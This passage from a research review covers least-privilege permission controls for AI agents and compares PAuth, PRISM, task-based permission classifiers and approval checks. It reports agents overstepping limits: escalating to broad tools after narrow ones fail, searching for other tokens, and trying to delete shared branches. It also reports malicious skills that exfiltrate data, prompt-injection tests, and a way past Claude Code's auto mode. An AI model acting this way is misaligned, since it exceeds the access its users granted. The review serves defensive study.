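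These results are excellent, but the researchers built the test themselves and assumed that every request was unambiguous. PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and read the user's whole request, including the parts that concern other services. A bank has good reason to prevent wrong payments, but thousands of smaller services would also have to install the software, and any that didn't would be unprotected.

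### Predicting a set of permissions

A less demanding approach is to read the request and predict which tools it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to do this for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The agent could use only permissions that the model predicted and its department was allowed to have. Noyan's model decides before the task begins, so a hijacked agent can't influence it afterwards, whereas another system, Conseca, writes a new policy each time the agent tries to act.

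For the bank request, a classifier of this kind would ideally grant permission to read balances and make transfers, and nothing else. That would stop the agent from emailing the balance to somebody, but not from paying the wrong person. With a balance of $1,200, the three approaches would treat the agent's calls like this:

| Proposed call | Progent-style rules above | Predicted permissions | PAuth |
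|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $300 to the Citi card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay $301 to the Citi card | Allowed | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Pay $300 to John | Refused | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Email the balance to John | Refused | Refused | Asks the user, if the email service uses PAuth |

Noyan measured how much risk the classifier removed, counting the most dangerous permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This is good evidence that permissions for each task can be much narrower than permissions for each role, at least in a simulated company.

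But the same system took away at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks. Those mistakes count as removed risk in the 84.4% figure, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided before the experiments that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which limits needless permissions, but no version met both conditions.

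Coding agents have similar trouble when they set permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. (Sharma and colleagues use the same name for their unrelated test of PAuth.) A model read each task, looked at the files and wrote a policy for which ones the agent could read, change or run. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), agents often left out necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones. A company therefore can't fix the policies just by trimming them, because some would then fail more often.

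Training can help with both problems. *From Procedures to Permissions* trained a model to choose which tools and folders to give the helper agents it delegated work to. The share of granted permissions that were appropriate rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for folders. Even with narrower permissions, the model completed 56.6% of its tasks, up from 45.0%.

Some tasks don't have a single smallest set of permissions. The bank agent could read the Citi balance through Citi's own service or from a statement in the user's email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that choosing between such sets is a security decision, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. Here most users would presumably prefer to keep the agent out of their email.

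### Testing which tools a task needs

For agents that repeat the same kinds of work, *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried a more direct method than trimming permissions from usage logs. The researchers removed tools from a simulated environment, reran the task and recorded whether the agent still succeeded.

In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It ran shell commands in 31% of its attempts, so someone setting its permissions from a usage log would have had reason to keep the shell. But when the researchers took the shell away, the agent read a copy of the logs instead and succeeded about as often. When they removed its ability to read those files, the success rate fell from 93% to 5%.

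PRISM uses such trials to train a model that predicts which sets of tools are sufficient for a task, then groups similar tasks into a few roles. It also tries to limit the blast radius, which is the largest share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach after taking over any one tool. Luo and colleagues calculate this by tracing how an attacker could move from one tool to another, for instance when the first returns data that the second accepts.

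They tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools, and compared it with Progent and with an agent that had every tool:

| | Tasks completed | Average tools available | Blast radius | Injection tests with a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% | 58.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% | 6.1% |

PRISM cut the agent's blast radius from 100% to 15.9%, and task success fell by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the agent's original permissions had contributed very little to its success, as Saltzer's 1973 diagnosis of programs would suggest.

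The comparison with Progent is less reliable because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's rules themselves, and its designers might have written better ones. All the tools were simulated, and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026. PRISM also relies on future tasks resembling the ones it was tested on. When it could not clearly match a task to one role, it granted only the tools that the two most likely roles shared and asked the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions and would presumably happen more often with unfamiliar work.

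*Aletheia* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent permissions requested in a coding project's instructions. It removes one permission from the sandbox, keeps the instructions unchanged and checks whether the finished code still passes its tests. To do this safely, an owner needs a realistic copy of the environment, which is easier to make for a code project than for a bank account.

### When a narrower tool would do

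Even a well-chosen set of permissions may include a broad tool that only some steps need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios to see whether they used broad tools only when necessary. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. For example, to answer a user's question about an appointment, the agent could read just the calendar or search the whole workspace, including email and files.

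The researchers made narrow tools fail with temporary problems, such as connection errors, and watched the agent for up to five turns. They counted the scenarios in which it used a broad tool while an untried narrow one remained. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

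Failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A broader permission doesn't repair a bad connection, though the test is fairly strict, since a person might also lose patience after two connection errors. The PocketOS agent also began searching for another token after something failed.

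General safety training didn't reliably reduce unnecessary use of broad tools. After one small model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse criminal requests evidently doesn't teach a model to choose the narrower of two legitimate tools.

Yang and colleagues then told the models to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before using a broader one. This instruction reduced the problem, but it had less effect once the narrow tools began to fail. Training on examples and rewarding restraint worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general knowledge and mathematics scores. *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which training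 another small model reduced its rate of errors involving excess access from 4.56% to 0.79%.

If a trained model still uses a broad tool it doesn't need in a quarter of difficult scenarios, it also needs limits outside the model. The training is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer bad decisions for those limits to stop.

### Putting a price on extra access

Parkinson and colleagues want agents to consider how much access they use when they plan. Under their proposal, "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others up to a limit its owner sets. Borrowed permissions expire automatically. Each minute the agent holds them uses up part of a budget that gradually refills, so it can conserve the budget by choosing a narrower tool or returning a permission early.

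The price depends partly on what a permission allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three abilities that the GitLost agent had:

```text
multiplier = 1 / (1 - share of the forbidden combination already present)
```

In the bank example, access to the balance would count as access to private data, one of the three parts, and set the multiplier at 1.5. Permission to make a transfer would add a second part, the ability to change something elsewhere, and raise the multiplier to 3. If the agent then asked to read a stranger's web page, which would add the third part, the system would refuse outright.

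Charging for access is a promising way to make an agent notice the cost of what it requests, but nobody has tested it yet. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a model that ignores an instruction after two failures might also ignore a price. Even then, the budget would limit how much extra access the agent could hold.

### Counting refusals, interruptions and delay

A system that refuses every action stops every attack, so evaluating a system requires counting both the attacks it stops and the legitimate actions it refuses. By Anthropic's count, the fast check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

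If an agent takes 200 actions in a session, the fast check alone would wrongly block about 17 of them. Both checks together would wrongly block fewer than one on average. Many people would turn off a system that interrupted them 17 times, as some Claude Code users had done with approval prompts, and would then have no protection. Using both checks could therefore prevent more harm in practice, even though they miss more dangerous actions than the fast check would if people left it on.

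The effect of wrong refusals also varies between agents. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies, such as limited network access and read-only files, and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model. A company that tests its policy with one model should probably test it again before switching to another. Agents can also fail when no outside control blocks them. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents take account of who has authorised what, concludes that training must reduce their failures on authorised requests.

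The delay caused by permission checks is easy to overlook because it depends on who or what makes the decision. An automatic check normally takes a second or less, but a question to the user can stop an overnight job until morning. A fair test of these controls would report how long tasks took and how many questions people had to answer, along with the attacks stopped. The percentage of actions that need approval can understate this burden, since even a low percentage may mean several interruptions in a long task.

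### Unclear and manipulated requests

Most real requests are less precise than the one about the two banks, and even that one is ambiguous. The user may have two Citi cards, or may mean the last statement's balance instead of today's. PAuth can enforce one interpretation exactly, but it can't determine which one the user meant. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate its interpretation and let the user confirm it before starting. Confirming an interpretation is similar to approving a plan, and Claude Code's users seem to approve plans more carefully than commands.

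Anthropic's classifier is supposed to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless someone has confirmed it. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Refusing the deletion is sensible because a mistake on the shared server is much harder to undo than one on the user's computer.

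Add-ons can also introduce actions that the user never requested. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 6,590 that did more than the user's task required. One skill was supposed to show a graph of the user's working hours, but its instructions also included sending the report and details of the computer to an outside Telegram account. Permissions based on the skill's instructions would have allowed it to send this data, whereas permissions based only on the user's request for a graph would not.

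This protection fails if an attacker can influence the request. Noyan warns that the task classifier will grant too much if somebody has tampered with the task's description. *Ajar* (2026) found that Claude Code's auto mode blocked some of the test actions but allowed all of them when the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message. That is partly reasonable, since users have to be able to authorise actions, but many people paste emails, error messages and web pages into their requests without reading them closely.

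PAuth's signature doesn't help in that case either. Suppose a user pastes in a fraudulent $4,000 invoice and asks the agent to pay it. The signed request includes the thief's account and the amount, so the bank would treat the payment as what the user wanted. The Progent-style rules from the bank example would still block it, because somebody wrote them before the invoice arrived and they allow payments only to the Citi card.
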